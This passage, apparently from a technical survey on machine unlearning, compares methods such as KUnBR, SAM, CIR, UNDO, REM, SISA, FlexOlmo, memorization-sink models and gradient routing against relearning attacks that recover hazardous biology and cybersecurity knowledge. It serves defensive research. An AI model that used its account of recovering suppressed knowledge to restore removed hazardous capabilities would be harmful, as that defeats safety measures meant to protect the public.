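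This edit would fall short of Deeb and Roger's strict definition even if it worked perfectly. It always replaces an athlete's sport with one of the two wrong ones, so anyone who knows the procedure can rule out the new sport and narrow the three options to two. If the three were equally likely to begin with, the edited weights still reveal 0.58 of the original 1.58 bits of information about each athlete's sport.

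### Unlearning one block at a time

The toy model also shows why longer training may not help. The gradient of the answer $g\,m_i$ with respect to the stored number $m_i$ is $g$. Once unlearning has lowered the gate to 0.1, the gradient reaching the stored numbers is a tenth of what it was, so further training hardly changes them.

Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, describe the same problem in language models. They call the layers that hide the knowledge "cover layers", and their method, KUnBR, works around them in four steps:

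1. Apply gradient difference to the whole model.
2. Estimate how much of the target knowledge each layer contains, group neighbouring layers into blocks, and select the blocks with the most.
3. Put a selected block from the unlearned model back into the original model, freeze all the other layers, and apply gradient difference again.
4. Return the block to the unlearned model.

In the toy model, step 3 amounts to fixing the gate at 1, so the only way to lower the answers is to lower the stored numbers.

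For step 2, the method uses the size of the gradient on the forget set as its measure of "knowledge density":

$$K_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\lVert \nabla_{\theta_\ell}\,\mathrm{CE} \rVert_1\right],$$

where $\theta_\ell$ stands for the weights of layer $\ell$. This measures how sensitive the loss is to a layer, which is not quite the same as what the layer stores. In the toy model before unlearning, each answer's gradient is 1 for the gate and 1 for the stored number, so both get the same density even though the gate stores no facts. Guo and colleagues met a version of this problem themselves. The density surged in the last two layers, which they attributed to those layers' role in producing output, and they excluded the blocks containing them.

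They used Deeb and Roger's test to compare KUnBR with five other methods, including gradient difference, RMU and NPO. These are the results for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, where guessing gives about 25%:

| Facts to forget | Before unlearning | Other methods, after retraining | KUnBR, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people's birth years | 99.3% | 73.8–88.5% | 43.9% |
| Hazardous knowledge | 65.6% | 52.2–66.8% | 38.8% |
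| Years of historical events | 63.2% | 50.6–68.3% | 36.0% |
| General exam questions | 54.7% | 38.8–59.2% | 28.0% |

Reinsertion contributes to this result, because without it KUnBR is ordinary gradient difference, which ended at 80.2% on the birth years. KUnBR also took slightly less time, at 17 minutes on one graphics processor compared with 20 for gradient difference.

Guo and colleagues had no model retrained without the birth years for comparison, but Deeb and Roger's model, which was never trained on them, gives a rough reference. It reached at most 31.2%, so KUnBR's 43.9% suggests that some knowledge remained. KUnBR's gains were smaller on the second model, Zephyr, where plain gradient difference did slightly better on birth years (46.5% against KUnBR's 47.1%).

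The method is also sensitive to its settings. In the developers' own tests of 12 combinations of block count and share of blocks selected, accuracy on historical dates after retraining ranged from 15% to 50%, with no clear pattern. In one combination, accuracy was 54% after unlearning and fell to 29% after retraining on other forgotten dates. Removal doesn't explain that drop, which makes the other low scores harder to interpret.

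### Looking for flat regions of the loss

Another approach treats relearning as an attack to prepare for during unlearning. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, look for weights at which the model would still fail on the forget set after any small change $\delta$:

$$\min_\theta \left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \rho} L_F(\theta + \delta) + \lambda\,L_R(\theta)\right].$$

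$L_F$ is a forget loss such as NPO's, $L_R$ is a retain loss, and $\rho$ is the size of the largest change considered. This is an application of sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a technique that researchers first developed to help models generalise. For small $\rho$, the worst change points along the gradient, and the forget term becomes approximately

$$L_F(\theta) + \rho\,\lVert\nabla_\theta L_F(\theta)\rVert.$$

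The second part penalises steep regions of the loss, where a small change to the weights would undo the edit. In practice, the developer shifts the weights by $\rho$ in the worst direction, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the unshifted weights.

A preference for flat regions can favour removal over suppression. Suppose the forget loss in the toy model is the sum of the five answers. Under suppression, the gate is at 0 and the stored numbers are at 1, so moving the gate by $\rho$ raises the sum by $5\rho$. Removal is flatter because no single weight restores all five answers. With the gate at 1 and the stored numbers at 0, an attacker making a change of the same total size does best by spreading it evenly over the five stored numbers, which raises the sum by $\sqrt{5}\,\rho$, or about $2.2\rho$.

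Fan and colleagues tested the method on hazardous biology questions with Zephyr. They retrained the unlearned models on small samples of the forget set itself:

| Retraining | Accuracy with NPO | Accuracy with NPO and SAM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 26% |
| 20 samples, one pass | 43% | 30% |
| 40 samples, one pass | 61% | 50% |
| 60 samples, one pass | 63% | 55% |
| 20 samples, three passes | 63% | 41% |

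SAM helped in every case, and remained fairly effective when the attack repeated the same 20 samples. With more samples, its advantage shrank from 13 percentage points to 8. The formula covers only changes up to size $\rho$, so nothing in it prevents recovery when training moves the weights further. At ten times the chosen $\rho$, the perturbations interfered with unlearning, so a larger value isn't an easy fix. Fan and colleagues also tried four other ways of smoothing the loss, such as adding random noise to the weights or averaging them over the run. All four helped, but less than SAM did.

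SAM is one of the few remedies here that other groups have tested, and their results are less favourable. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* found small and inconsistent gains, often with a loss of general ability. Lee, Foote and colleagues (not the Lee, Hwang and colleagues who studied localisation) found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) that models unlearned with SAM deteriorated substantially under longer retraining. Their experiments did include a retrained reference, and SAM fell short of it.

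### Changing the minor components of representations

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* offers a different explanation of why unlearning is easy to reverse. The researchers recorded a model's activations on forget text and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which they varied most. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation, and many minor ones accounted for the rest. Unlearning mainly moved the activations along the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that movement.

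A simplified, linear analysis in the paper gives the share of the change along component $k$ that relearning reverses after $T$ steps as roughly

$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that component and $c$ is a constant. If one component has 100 times the variance of another, then by the time relearning has reversed 90% of the change along the first, it has reversed about 2% along the second. Dominant components are common to many texts, so almost any similar text pushes them back, much as any of the five facts reopens the shared gate. Minor components differ more from text to text.

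The proposed method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), subtracts the dominant components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss. One can add it to RMU or to MLP Breaking, which pushes the MLP outputs on forget text until they are at right angles to the original outputs. A related technique by Sondej and Yang, called CIR, removes the dominant components from the gradient instead. Here are the results for hazardous biology in Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, after retraining on 80% of the forgotten facts and testing on the rest:

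| Method | After unlearning | After retraining | General exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.0% | not applicable | 65.1% |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9% | 58.8% | 58.7% |
| MLP Breaking with MCU | 29.1% | 57.5% | 60.3% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% | 64.8% |
| MLP Breaking with both | 22.8% | 26.4% | 64.5% |

The last row is among the best evidence that an ordinary pretrained model can be edited to pass this test. With both techniques, accuracy after retraining stayed near chance, at 31.6% on cybersecurity and 30.9% on historical dates, and the model lost less than one percentage point on the general exam. CIR produced most of the improvement, while MCU alone added little to MLP Breaking. This is therefore a favourable outside test of CIR, but the evidence for MCU comes from its own developers.

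To check whether the choice of directions mattered, the researchers also tried removing the same number of middle-ranking or random directions. Cybersecurity accuracy after retraining was then about 37%, no better than with CIR alone.

Neither technique was compared with a retrained reference. Under the formula, the change also reverses slowly, but the reversed share still approaches 1 as training continues. A second argument in the paper suggests that the gradients along minor components cancel out over a batch, so an attacker might never rebuild those components. Even so, an edit could resist retraining because it thoroughly obstructs the knowledge without erasing it. The paper leaves attacks through adversarial prompts and weight rounding for future work.

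### Training a new network on the old one's outputs

Every method so far starts from the original weights. Lee and colleagues tested whether this is why remains are left behind. They trained a 100-million-parameter language model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and trained a reference model from scratch on the English alone. The reference's outputs were a perfect target for unlearning Korean, so they trained the first model to match its output probabilities on both languages until the two behaved almost identically.

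The matched model behaved as well as an unlearned model could, but when Lee and colleagues fine-tuned it and the reference on Korean, it learned the language much faster. A third network, which started from random weights and copied the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the reference. An experiment on arithmetic, with multiplication and division as the forgotten skills, gave the same pattern. The two copying networks had the same teacher, so the residue must have come from the matched model's starting weights.

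Training one network (the student) to reproduce another's outputs (the teacher's) is called distillation. It can leave hidden knowledge behind because the student never has access to the teacher's weights. In the toy model, a teacher with a closed gate answers 0 to every fact, whether its stored numbers are 1 or 0, so the student has no way to find out which. More generally, let $Y$ be a forgotten answer and $O$ everything the student receives, meaning the training text and the teacher's outputs on it. For a student that starts from random weights,

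$$I(\theta_{\text{student}};\,Y) \le I(O;\,Y).$$

The student's weights can't contain more information about the answer than the student received. If neither the teacher's outputs nor the text contains any information about it, the removal meets the strict definition.

The condition on the outputs is hard to meet, because a badly suppressed teacher, like the Llama 3 model that was right 59% of the time when it named an option, can pass its knowledge on to its student. The quality of the teacher mattered in the arithmetic experiment. MaxEnt produced a teacher with 80% accuracy on the retained skills and 1.3% on the forgotten ones. RMU's teacher had 62% and 6.8%, and its student was less resistant to relearning than MaxEnt's.

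Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues developed a partial version called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model's weights $\theta'$ and then repairs them by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta' + \alpha\beta N.$$

$N$ is random noise of the kind normally used to initialise a network. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, every weight shrinks to 40% of its value and gains a little noise. The unlearned model then serves as the teacher until the student has regained 95% of its performance on retained material or has gone through the training data once. Greater damage increased resistance but required more repair. The amount of shrinking mattered much more than the amount of noise.

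At its strongest, UNDO resisted relearning as well as the retrained reference did. Lee and colleagues report that it took 60 to 80% as much compute as retraining, but they counted training steps, and a distillation step also requires running the teacher. Running a teacher of the same size adds roughly a third to the computation of a normal training step, so the total would be about 80 to 107% of retraining, unless the developer had stored the teacher's outputs in advance. UNDO saves more on labelling, because the developer needs to label only about 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires a decision on every document. A company that already plans to distil a model to make it cheaper to run can also unlearn first with little extra compute.

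The results are weaker for a realistic model. Lee and colleagues used UNDO to try to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. They shrank the weights by only a quarter and repaired them with text equal to 0.015% of the original training corpus. The models became more resistant, but their general exam scores were 4.88% lower on average, and other methods reached a similar trade-off between resistance and exam scores. Lee and colleagues suspect that the repair was too short. The experiment had no retrained model for comparison, since nobody had pretrained a Gemma without the hazardous material.

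UNDO's developers ran these tests themselves, but Siddiqui and colleagues' weight distortion is based on a similar idea, and it resisted recovery better than most edits to their image classifiers. Both results support the claim that changing weights can remove knowledge, but the strongest version keeps almost none of the old weights. A student that starts from random weights is closer to a retrained model than to an edited one, except that it learns from a teacher's outputs instead of filtered data.

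### Adding neurons to collect the unwanted knowledge

Another remedy combines a weight edit with a removable part. *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) studies image classifiers trained on some corrupted data, such as mislabelled pictures, when the developer has found only a fraction of it. The rest is still in the retain set, so any repair using that set risks teaching the model the corruption again.

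REM first adds new neurons with random weights to the trained network. It then applies NPO to the old part, using only the corrupted examples the developer has found. This lowers the model's general accuracy, so REM trains the enlarged network on all the data to restore it. Every image passes through the old part but only some of the new neurons. The known corrupted images all use the same set of new neurons, so the network learns the corruption there. Each of the other images gets its own random set. During this training, NPO continues to remove the corruption from the old part. Finally, the developer deletes the new neurons.

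Schoepf and colleagues tested three kinds of corruption: random wrong labels, two classes with swapped labels, and a visual trigger that made the model predict one fixed class. The developer knew between 10% and 100% of the corrupted images. Averaged over all these cases on CIFAR-10, the results were:

| Method | Correct answers on corrupted images | Accuracy on clean test images |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 35.3% | 89.9% |
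| Retraining without the known corrupted images | 53.6% | 90.5% |
| NPO | 64.8% | 87.6% |
| REM | 81.2% | 90.5% |

REM beat retraining here because the retrained model learned from the corrupted images nobody had found. This task calls for a model trained without any of the corrupted data, which Triantafillou and colleagues call $F^{\text{full}}$, and not just without the forget set $F$.

The new neurons did collect the corruption. In a test with the trigger, where the developer knew half the affected images, the old part of the network at first gave the attacker's label for 99% of them. After unlearning, this fell to about 10%, the rate expected by chance. The enlarged network still gave the attacker's label. But redirection explains only some of REM's advantage. When Schoepf and colleagues replaced redirection with ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set, while still using NPO, the model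 classified 77.3% of the corrupted images correctly.

Both of their measures score predictions, so they can't show whether the old weights still hold the corruption. Adding new neurons, which start empty, doesn't remove it from the weights that already store it. Schoepf and colleagues note that the old part must lose the information first, since the network would otherwise keep using the neurons that already have it. REM uses NPO for that step, but NPO has often suppressed knowledge in language models without removing it. If NPO only suppresses the corruption, it remains in the old weights after the new neurons are deleted. A module planned before training avoids this problem in principle, because the unwanted knowledge can go into the module from the start.

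## Can each source of data have its own removable part?

The simplest way to plan for removal is to give each source of data its own weights from the start. In the strictest version, no two sources update the same weight.

### Separate models

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) introduced the sharding method SISA, which stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. The developer randomly divides the training examples into shards and trains a separate model on each. The models never exchange weights or gradients, and they all vote on each new input. To delete an example, the developer retrains only the model whose shard held it.

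Slicing shortens retraining. The developer divides each shard into slices, adds them to the training data one after another, and saves the weights before each addition. Retraining can then start from the last save before the deleted example was added. On average this makes retraining at most 1.5 times as fast, because deleting an example from an early slice means repeating almost all of the training.

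SISA guarantees exact unlearning, so nobody has to probe the weights afterwards. But the result is equivalent to a retrained set of small models that vote, which may be much less accurate than one model trained on all the remaining data.

The savings shrink when the developer handles many requests together. With $S$ shards, a random deletion misses a given shard with probability $1 - 1/S$, and $K$ random deletions all miss it with probability $(1-1/S)^K$. The expected number of shards to retrain is therefore

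$$S\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{S}\right)^{K}\right].$$

If 10 deletions are spread at random across 20 equal shards, they affect an average of $20 \times (1 - 0.95^{10})$, or about 8, shards. Deleting ten examples therefore requires retraining on about 40% of the data, even if the dataset contains millions of examples.

| Random deletions handled together | Shards to retrain, out of 20 |
|---|---|
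| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 8.0 |
| 20 | 12.8 |
| 60 | 19.1 |

Bourtoule and colleagues find that sharding saves time only while there are fewer than about three deletion requests per shard. More shards would allow more requests, but each model would then learn from less data. On an easy task, predicting from shopping records, using 20 shards with 50 slices each made processing 8 deletions 4.6 times as fast as full retraining and reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points.

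The same arrangement did badly on ImageNet, a set of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Each of the 20 models trained on about 64 photographs per class, compared with 1,281 for a single model trained on the full set. The share of test photographs with the right label among the top five guesses fell by 19 percentage points, and processing 39 deletions was only 1.36 times as fast as full retraining.

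Starting every model from a network already trained on public images recovers most of the lost accuracy. In a test with 10 shards on a different set of photographs, top-five accuracy fell by less than one point and top-one accuracy by about four. But the public images then influence every model, so the guarantee no longer covers those images.

### One expert per data set

Separate language models would take a lot of compute to run, since every model has to process every token. A mixture of experts separates only part of the network. Each transformer block has several MLPs, called experts, and a rule for choosing which of them process each token. If every data set has its own expert, a developer can withdraw a data set by deleting its expert, without retraining.

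In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) trained transformers with eight experts per block, one for each kind of text, such as court opinions, medical papers or Reddit comments. During training, a document passes only through the expert for its kind. When the kind is unknown, the model weights the experts by how well each has predicted the text so far. For example, if the medical and news experts start with equal weights and the medical expert gives the text four times the probability that the news expert does, their weights become 80% and 20%.

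To test removal, they switched off one expert at a time and measured perplexity on its kind of text. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and a perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. For comparison, they retrained the model with that kind of text replaced by old books from Project Gutenberg. These are some of the results:

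| Perplexity on | Expert on | Expert off | Retrained without this text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newswire sentences | 13.7 | 25.5 | 30.4 |
| Medical papers | 12.4 | 18.6 | 21.9 |
| Court opinions | 8.9 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| Web text | 20.9 | 27.3 | 25.4 |
| Average of all eight kinds | 18.2 | 28.5 | 30.6 |

On six of the eight kinds of text, the model with the expert turned off still predicted the text better than the retrained model. Gururangan and colleagues say that removing an expert doesn't guarantee complete forgetting, because the shared attention layers and token embeddings learn from all eight kinds. On the other two, web text and one collection of news articles, the retrained model did better, perhaps because it could use its extra expert for books.

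In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) closed this gap by freezing the parts of the model that all the data sets share. They first trained a model with 7 billion parameters on public web text. Each data owner takes a copy, adds a second expert to every block, and trains only the new expert and its routing vector, leaving the public expert and the attention layers frozen. The routing vector gives the expert a score for each token, and each token goes to the experts with the highest scores. Because every new expert was trained alongside the same public expert, the developer can combine them all in one model without training on the pooled data.

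When a data owner withdraws, the developer deletes the owner's expert and its routing vector. The owner's data never changed any other weight, so the remaining model is the same as if the owner had never taken part.

An optional step weakens this guarantee slightly. After combining the experts, the developer can tune all the routing vectors on public documents that a classifier picked for their resemblance to each private data set. Because the selection depends on the private data, a faint trace of a withdrawn data set can remain in the other vectors. Skipping this step lowered the average score on a range of tasks from 52.4 to 51.3 in a model with eight data sets. In a test, removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news but barely changed its performance on unrelated tasks.

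### What separation costs

Experts that train separately can't learn from each other's data. Shi and colleagues measured the cost with four data sets (public web text, mathematics, educational text and code) by also training an ordinary mixture of experts on all of them together:

| Model | Average score | Score on coding |
|---|---|---|
| Public data only | 36.9 | 1.0 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 | 17.3 |
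| Joint training, same compute, half the data | 46.3 | 22.2 |
| Joint training, twice the compute, same data | 51.5 | 27.0 |

With the same data, joint training scored 3.7 points higher on average than FlexOlmo, though it needed twice the compute. With the same compute, FlexOlmo scored slightly higher on average but still lower on coding. Training separately is therefore a bigger disadvantage when good data are scarce than when compute is scarce.

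DEMix shows that joint learning matters most for text that overlaps with many other kinds, such as web text. In the largest models, using only the matching expert gave the same average perplexity as an ordinary transformer, 13.8. The matching expert did worse on web text (14.6 against 13.8) and better on product reviews (12.6 against 14.0), which differ from most other text.

The number of parameters is a harder limit. FlexOlmo grew from 7 to 37 billion parameters to add seven private data sets, or about 4.3 billion for each. The largest DEMix model had 7 billion, compared with 1.3 billion for the ordinary transformer, which is about 0.8 billion per expert. An expert with 0.8 billion parameters may be reasonable for a newspaper's archive, but one for each of Wikipedia's roughly 6 million articles would require about 5 quadrillion parameters. No single article contains enough text to train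 an expert, either.

### A separate combination of neurons for each source

Natively unlearnable large language models, or NULLs, give each source its own combination of neurons instead of neurons of its own. In the version that Ghosal and colleagues trained on Wikipedia, each MLP layer has 500 backbone neurons, which are active on every article, and a pool of 8,000 sink neurons. Each article uses 100 of the sinks. Leaving aside some details of the architecture, the layer's output for source $s$ is

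$$\text{MLP}_s(x) = b + \sum_{j \in B} v_j\,\sigma(w_j \cdot x + b_j) + \sum_{j \in M_s} v_j\,\sigma(w_j \cdot x + b_j),$$

where $B$ is the backbone and $M_s$ is the source's mask, the set of 100 sink neurons assigned to it. The model multiplies the outputs of the other 7,900 sinks by zero, so they don't affect the prediction and the article's gradient doesn't change their weights.

A pseudo-random number generator turns each article's title into a mask. The mask looks random but is the same every time, so nobody has to store 6 million masks. Two articles on the same subject get masks that are no more alike than those of any other two articles.

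Each of one article's 100 sinks has a probability of 100/8,000, or 1.25%, of also being in another article's mask. The expected overlap between two articles is therefore

$$100 \times \frac{100}{8{,}000} = 1.25 \text{ neurons},$$

and about 28% of pairs have no sink neuron in common. The pool allows around $10^{232}$ different masks, so it won't run out of combinations. The individual neurons are still heavily shared, however. Each sink neuron belongs to 1.25% of 6 million masks, which is 75,000 articles, whereas only one data set ever trains an expert in FlexOlmo.

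Articles share some sink neurons, which affects how a developer can delete an article. The developer can stop the model from ever using the article's mask, which takes no training but leaves every weight in place. Alternatively, the developer can permanently zero the article's 100 sink neurons, but any other article would then lose an average of 1.25 of its own 100. One such deletion may do little harm, but 55 would remove about half of all the sink neurons. Ghosal and colleagues mention both options and used the first in their tests.

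To answer a question, the model must also choose a mask. It compares the question's embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the text, with an embedding of each source, and activates the sinks of the closest one. If that source has been deleted, it uses the next closest one. A question that draws on several articles still activates only one article's sinks, a problem that Ghosal and colleagues leave open.

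### Why would source-specific facts settle in the sinks?

The training data doesn't mark which facts are specific to one article. The backbone is active on every article and gets a gradient from every fact, so it could store them all. The argument that it won't comes from *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025), an earlier paper by the same three researchers about text that a model memorises because it appears many times in the training data.

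The first attempt to force a separation used a form of gradient routing. Training on repeated texts updated only a group of "memorization neurons", while training on all other texts updated only the remaining neurons. The resulting model predicted new text worse than an ordinary model did, because the remaining neurons learned nothing from the repeated texts. Deleting the memorization neurons made the predictions even worse, and this damage grew as training continued.

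The two-weight example shows how this damage can arise. In the original example, the module for fact A was active only on A, and deleting it left the answer to fact B at 1. Suppose the module is also active on B, although only A can update it. Training then settles at (0.375, 0.5) for the shared weights and (0.625, 0) for the module, which together answer both facts correctly. Deleting the module now lowers the answer to B to 0.625, because the shared weights had learned only the part of B that the module didn't supply. This problem is called co-adaptation.

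Sinks address both difficulties. The backbone learns from every text, and it can't come to rely on any given sink because that sink is usually inactive. The explanation for why the backbone doesn't also memorise the texts depends on interference.

Consider a fact that only one article states. Whenever the article appears, a training step raises the score of the right token. In other texts that token is wrong, so training on them lowers its score a little, by an amount that depends on how similarly the texts activate the same neurons. Ghosal and colleagues prove bounds on the result for a simplified layer in which only the outgoing weights change. Both bounds have roughly the form

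$$\gamma\left[k(1-c) - \rho\,\epsilon\,(N-k)\,c\right],$$

where $\gamma$ is the learning rate, $N$ is the number of training steps, $k$ is the number of steps on this article, $c$ is the probability the model gives the token, and $\epsilon$ is the similarity of the activations. The important quantity is $\rho$, the share of other texts on which the neurons are active. It is 1 for the backbone and 0.0125 for the sinks in the Wikipedia model.

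Suppose the article accounts for 10 of 10,000 steps, with $c = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$. The steps on the article raise the score by $9.9\gamma$ in both groups of neurons. The other 9,990 steps lower it by about $10\gamma$ in the backbone, which cancels the increase, but by only $0.12\gamma$ in the sinks, which keep almost all of it.

In real training, $c$ changes, which should strengthen the effect. Once the sinks predict the token well, the loss on the article is small, so the backbone learns little more from it. Interference from other articles then gradually erases what the backbone had already stored. A fact that many articles state stays in the backbone, because those articles all strengthen it there but share hardly any sinks.

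The experiments from 2025 support the argument, but the separation was far from complete, because the shared neurons evidently memorised some of the repeated text too. Ghosal and colleagues trained a model with 344 million parameters on 20,000 children's stories, plus 100 stories that it saw 128 times each. Ordinary training brought the loss on the repeated stories close to zero. When they trained the model with sinks and then deleted the sinks, its loss on those stories was about two thirds that of a model that hadn't memorised them. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, deleting the sinks closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated text and the loss on new text.

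Other results are also consistent with interference playing this role. In the smaller model, each story activated 30% of the sink pool. Raising that share to 70% exposed each sink to far more interference, and more of the memorised text stayed in the shared neurons. Giving a repeated story the wrong mask 10% of the time did little harm, but doing so half the time weakened the separation. Each article in the Wikipedia model activates only 1.25% of the pool, so by this argument the model should separate sources much better.

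### Removing one article from Wikipedia

Ghosal and colleagues trained a billion-parameter transformer on Wikipedia for seven epochs, about 32 billion tokens in total. When a training sequence contained several articles, they blocked attention between the articles, because facts from one could otherwise have reached another's sinks.

To test what the model had learned, they had GPT-5 turn sentences from the articles into fill-in-the-blank questions with plausible wrong answers. The truth ratio compares the probability of the right answer $\hat a$ with the average probability of the set $W$ of wrong ones:

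$$\text{TR} = \frac{P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{a \in W} P(a \mid q)^{1/|a|}}.$$

The exponents adjust for length, so that an answer of several tokens isn't at a disadvantage. If the adjusted probability is 0.3 for the right answer and 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2 for the wrong ones, the truth ratio is 0.3/0.15 = 2. A fact counts as recalled if the ratio is above 1.

They then compared three conditions: the article's own sinks on, its sinks off with those of the closest other article on instead, and a model retrained without the article. The results differed between the three kinds of fact:

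| Kind of fact | Article's sinks on | Article's sinks off | Retrained without the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique (only this article states it) | Recalled | Mostly lost | Lost, by definition |
| Inferred (only this article states it, but the model can work it out) | Recalled | Still recalled | Recalled, by definition |
| Shared (several articles state it) | Recalled | Still recalled | Recalled |

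The entries marked "by definition" are labeled that way because the retrained model's answers determine which facts count as unique and which as inferred. The agreement between the middle and last columns is a finding, since the model with its sinks off was not guaranteed to lose the same facts as the retrained model. Post-hoc methods have trouble separating unique facts from inferred ones, because this requires knowing what a model could have worked out without the article.

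Some of this success may come from the neighbouring article's sinks. For example, an article about a river's tributary could help the model infer facts about the river. Ghosal and colleagues give the closest article as one possible source of inferred facts. The result therefore describes the backbone together with a neighbour's sinks rather than the backbone alone, which is fine if the model will always run this way. The agreement is also between averages over facts, so it doesn't show that removal worked for every article.

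Ghosal and colleagues also tried NPO and gradient ascent, with up to five passes over the target article. Both methods reduced the truth ratio on facts from related articles about as fast as on facts specific to the target, as one would expect when related facts overlap in the weights. But these runs may make post-hoc methods look weaker than they are, because the paper describes no retain term for them, and NPO's best results on TOFU depended on one.

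Further experiments on a quarter of Wikipedia varied the masks. With a smaller pool of sinks, the masks overlapped more and the model recalled fewer facts with the sinks on. With the sinks off, it was slightly further from the retrained model, which indicates some leakage into the backbone. Giving each article more sinks while holding the overlap fixed let the model learn more without making the article harder to remove. Going from 50 to 250 sinks per article raised the average truth ratio from about 1 to 5.8 with the sinks on and had no consistent effect with them off.

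### Does the backbone still learn from everything?

If the masks prevented joint learning, NULLs should do worse than an ordinary transformer on general tests. Ghosal and colleagues compared it with a transformer of the same size on four sets of multiple-choice questions:

| Test | NULLs | Standard transformer | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 42.8% | 43.4% | 25% |
| Winogrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 53.0% | 51.0% | 50% |
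| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 64.3% | 64.5% | 50% |
| SciQ (science exams) | 63.9% | 63.1% | 25% |
| Average | 56.0% | 55.5% | 37.5% |

The differences are small. The gap is larger than the reported standard deviations (0.9 to 1.6 points) only on Winogrande, where NULLs did better by two percentage points. The two models also recalled article-specific facts about equally well. So the masks did not visibly reduce performance at this size, a clear advantage over SISA, which lost 19 points on ImageNet. But both models are weak. They score close to chance on Winogrande, so that test could hardly have revealed a loss of ability. Nobody knows yet whether the result holds for much larger models, or whether the separation survives the further training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot.

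NULLs also lacks the guarantee that SISA and FlexOlmo provide. Every article updates the backbone, and the claim that article-specific facts don't stay there depends on an argument about a simplified layer and on measurements, including a relearning test on a model trained with the Harry Potter books as a single source. The developer has to define the sources before training, and a removal request may not match any of them.

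The interference argument also implies that separate masks may not remove a fact that several sources contain. Suppose 200 virology papers describe the same dangerous technique and each paper has its own mask. The papers reinforce the technique in the backbone, so the model may still know it after the developer switches off all 200 masks. Keeping the technique is correct when the developer removes only one paper, because the model would have learned it from the other 199 anyway, but it is a failure when the developer wants to remove the whole subject. To do that, the developer would have to identify all the virology papers before training and give them a single shared mask.

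## Can a whole subject be confined to a removable part of a shared network?

Assigning all the virology papers to a single module works only if training keeps virology out of the weights used for other subjects. It is also impossible to label every passage about virology in a large training set. Gradient routing, which controls which weights each piece of text can change, addresses both problems.

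### Gradient routing

Cloud and colleagues introduced the idea in *Gradient Routing*. A training step has two stages. In the forward pass the network computes its prediction, and in the backward pass it computes the gradient by working from the loss back through the layers. Gradient routing leaves the forward pass alone and changes the backward pass. For a training example $z_i$, the gradient at a point $v$ in the network is a sum over the points $u$ that $v$ feeds into, and the developer multiplies each term by a chosen number $\alpha$:

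$$\frac{\tilde\partial L(z_i)}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_{u} \alpha^{i}_{(v,u)}\,\frac{\tilde\partial L(z_i)}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u(z_i)}{\partial v}.$$

If every $\alpha$ is 1, this is ordinary training. Setting an $\alpha$ to 0 stops the example from changing any weights through that connection. The $\alpha$ values can differ between examples, or even between tokens.

To remove a capability, Cloud and colleagues used a procedure with three steps:

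1. Expand: add new neurons with random weights to some of the layers.
2. Route: train the whole network from scratch, but on chosen tokens in the forget set, lower the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, sometimes below zero.
3. Ablate: delete the new neurons, then fine-tune briefly on retain data to repair the damage.

The repair step mattered because deleting the module damaged more than the network's knowledge of biology. In their largest model, which had 0.7 billion parameters, they routed 20 tokens such as "COVID", "RNA" and "virus" to the virology module. Deleting the module raised the loss on biology papers from 2.60 to 4.28, and the loss on ordinary educational web pages even more, from 2.93 to 4.86, because the rest of the network had come to depend on the module for all kinds of text. After 32 steps of fine-tuning on web text and a short retraining on two biology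 papers, the loss was still 0.18 above its original value on biology but only 0.03 above it on web text, so the module did hold something specific to biology.

### Protecting weights instead of activations

These experiments masked the gradient at the activations, which protects the shared weights only partly. In the formula for an MLP layer, hidden unit $j$ has the activation $a_j = \sigma(w_j \cdot x + b_j)$ and adds $v_j a_j$ to the output. If $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that output, the unit's two sets of weights have the gradients

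$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_j} = a_j\,\delta, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j} = (v_j \cdot \delta)\,\sigma'(w_j \cdot x + b_j)\,x.$$

Masking the gradient at a unit's activation replaces $v_j \cdot \delta$ with zero. This leaves the incoming weights $w_j$ unchanged, but the outgoing weights $v_j$ still change because their gradient doesn't contain that term. Training on virology text would therefore keep altering the outgoing weights of every shared unit.

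The mask also distorts what earlier layers learn. Suppose a weight in an earlier layer's module affects the correct token's score through two later units. Increasing the weight by 1 raises the score by 3 through a shared unit and lowers it by 1 through a module unit. The total effect is +2, so training should increase the weight. If the developer masks the shared unit's activation, only the −1 reaches the earlier layer. Training then decreases the weight and makes the prediction worse.

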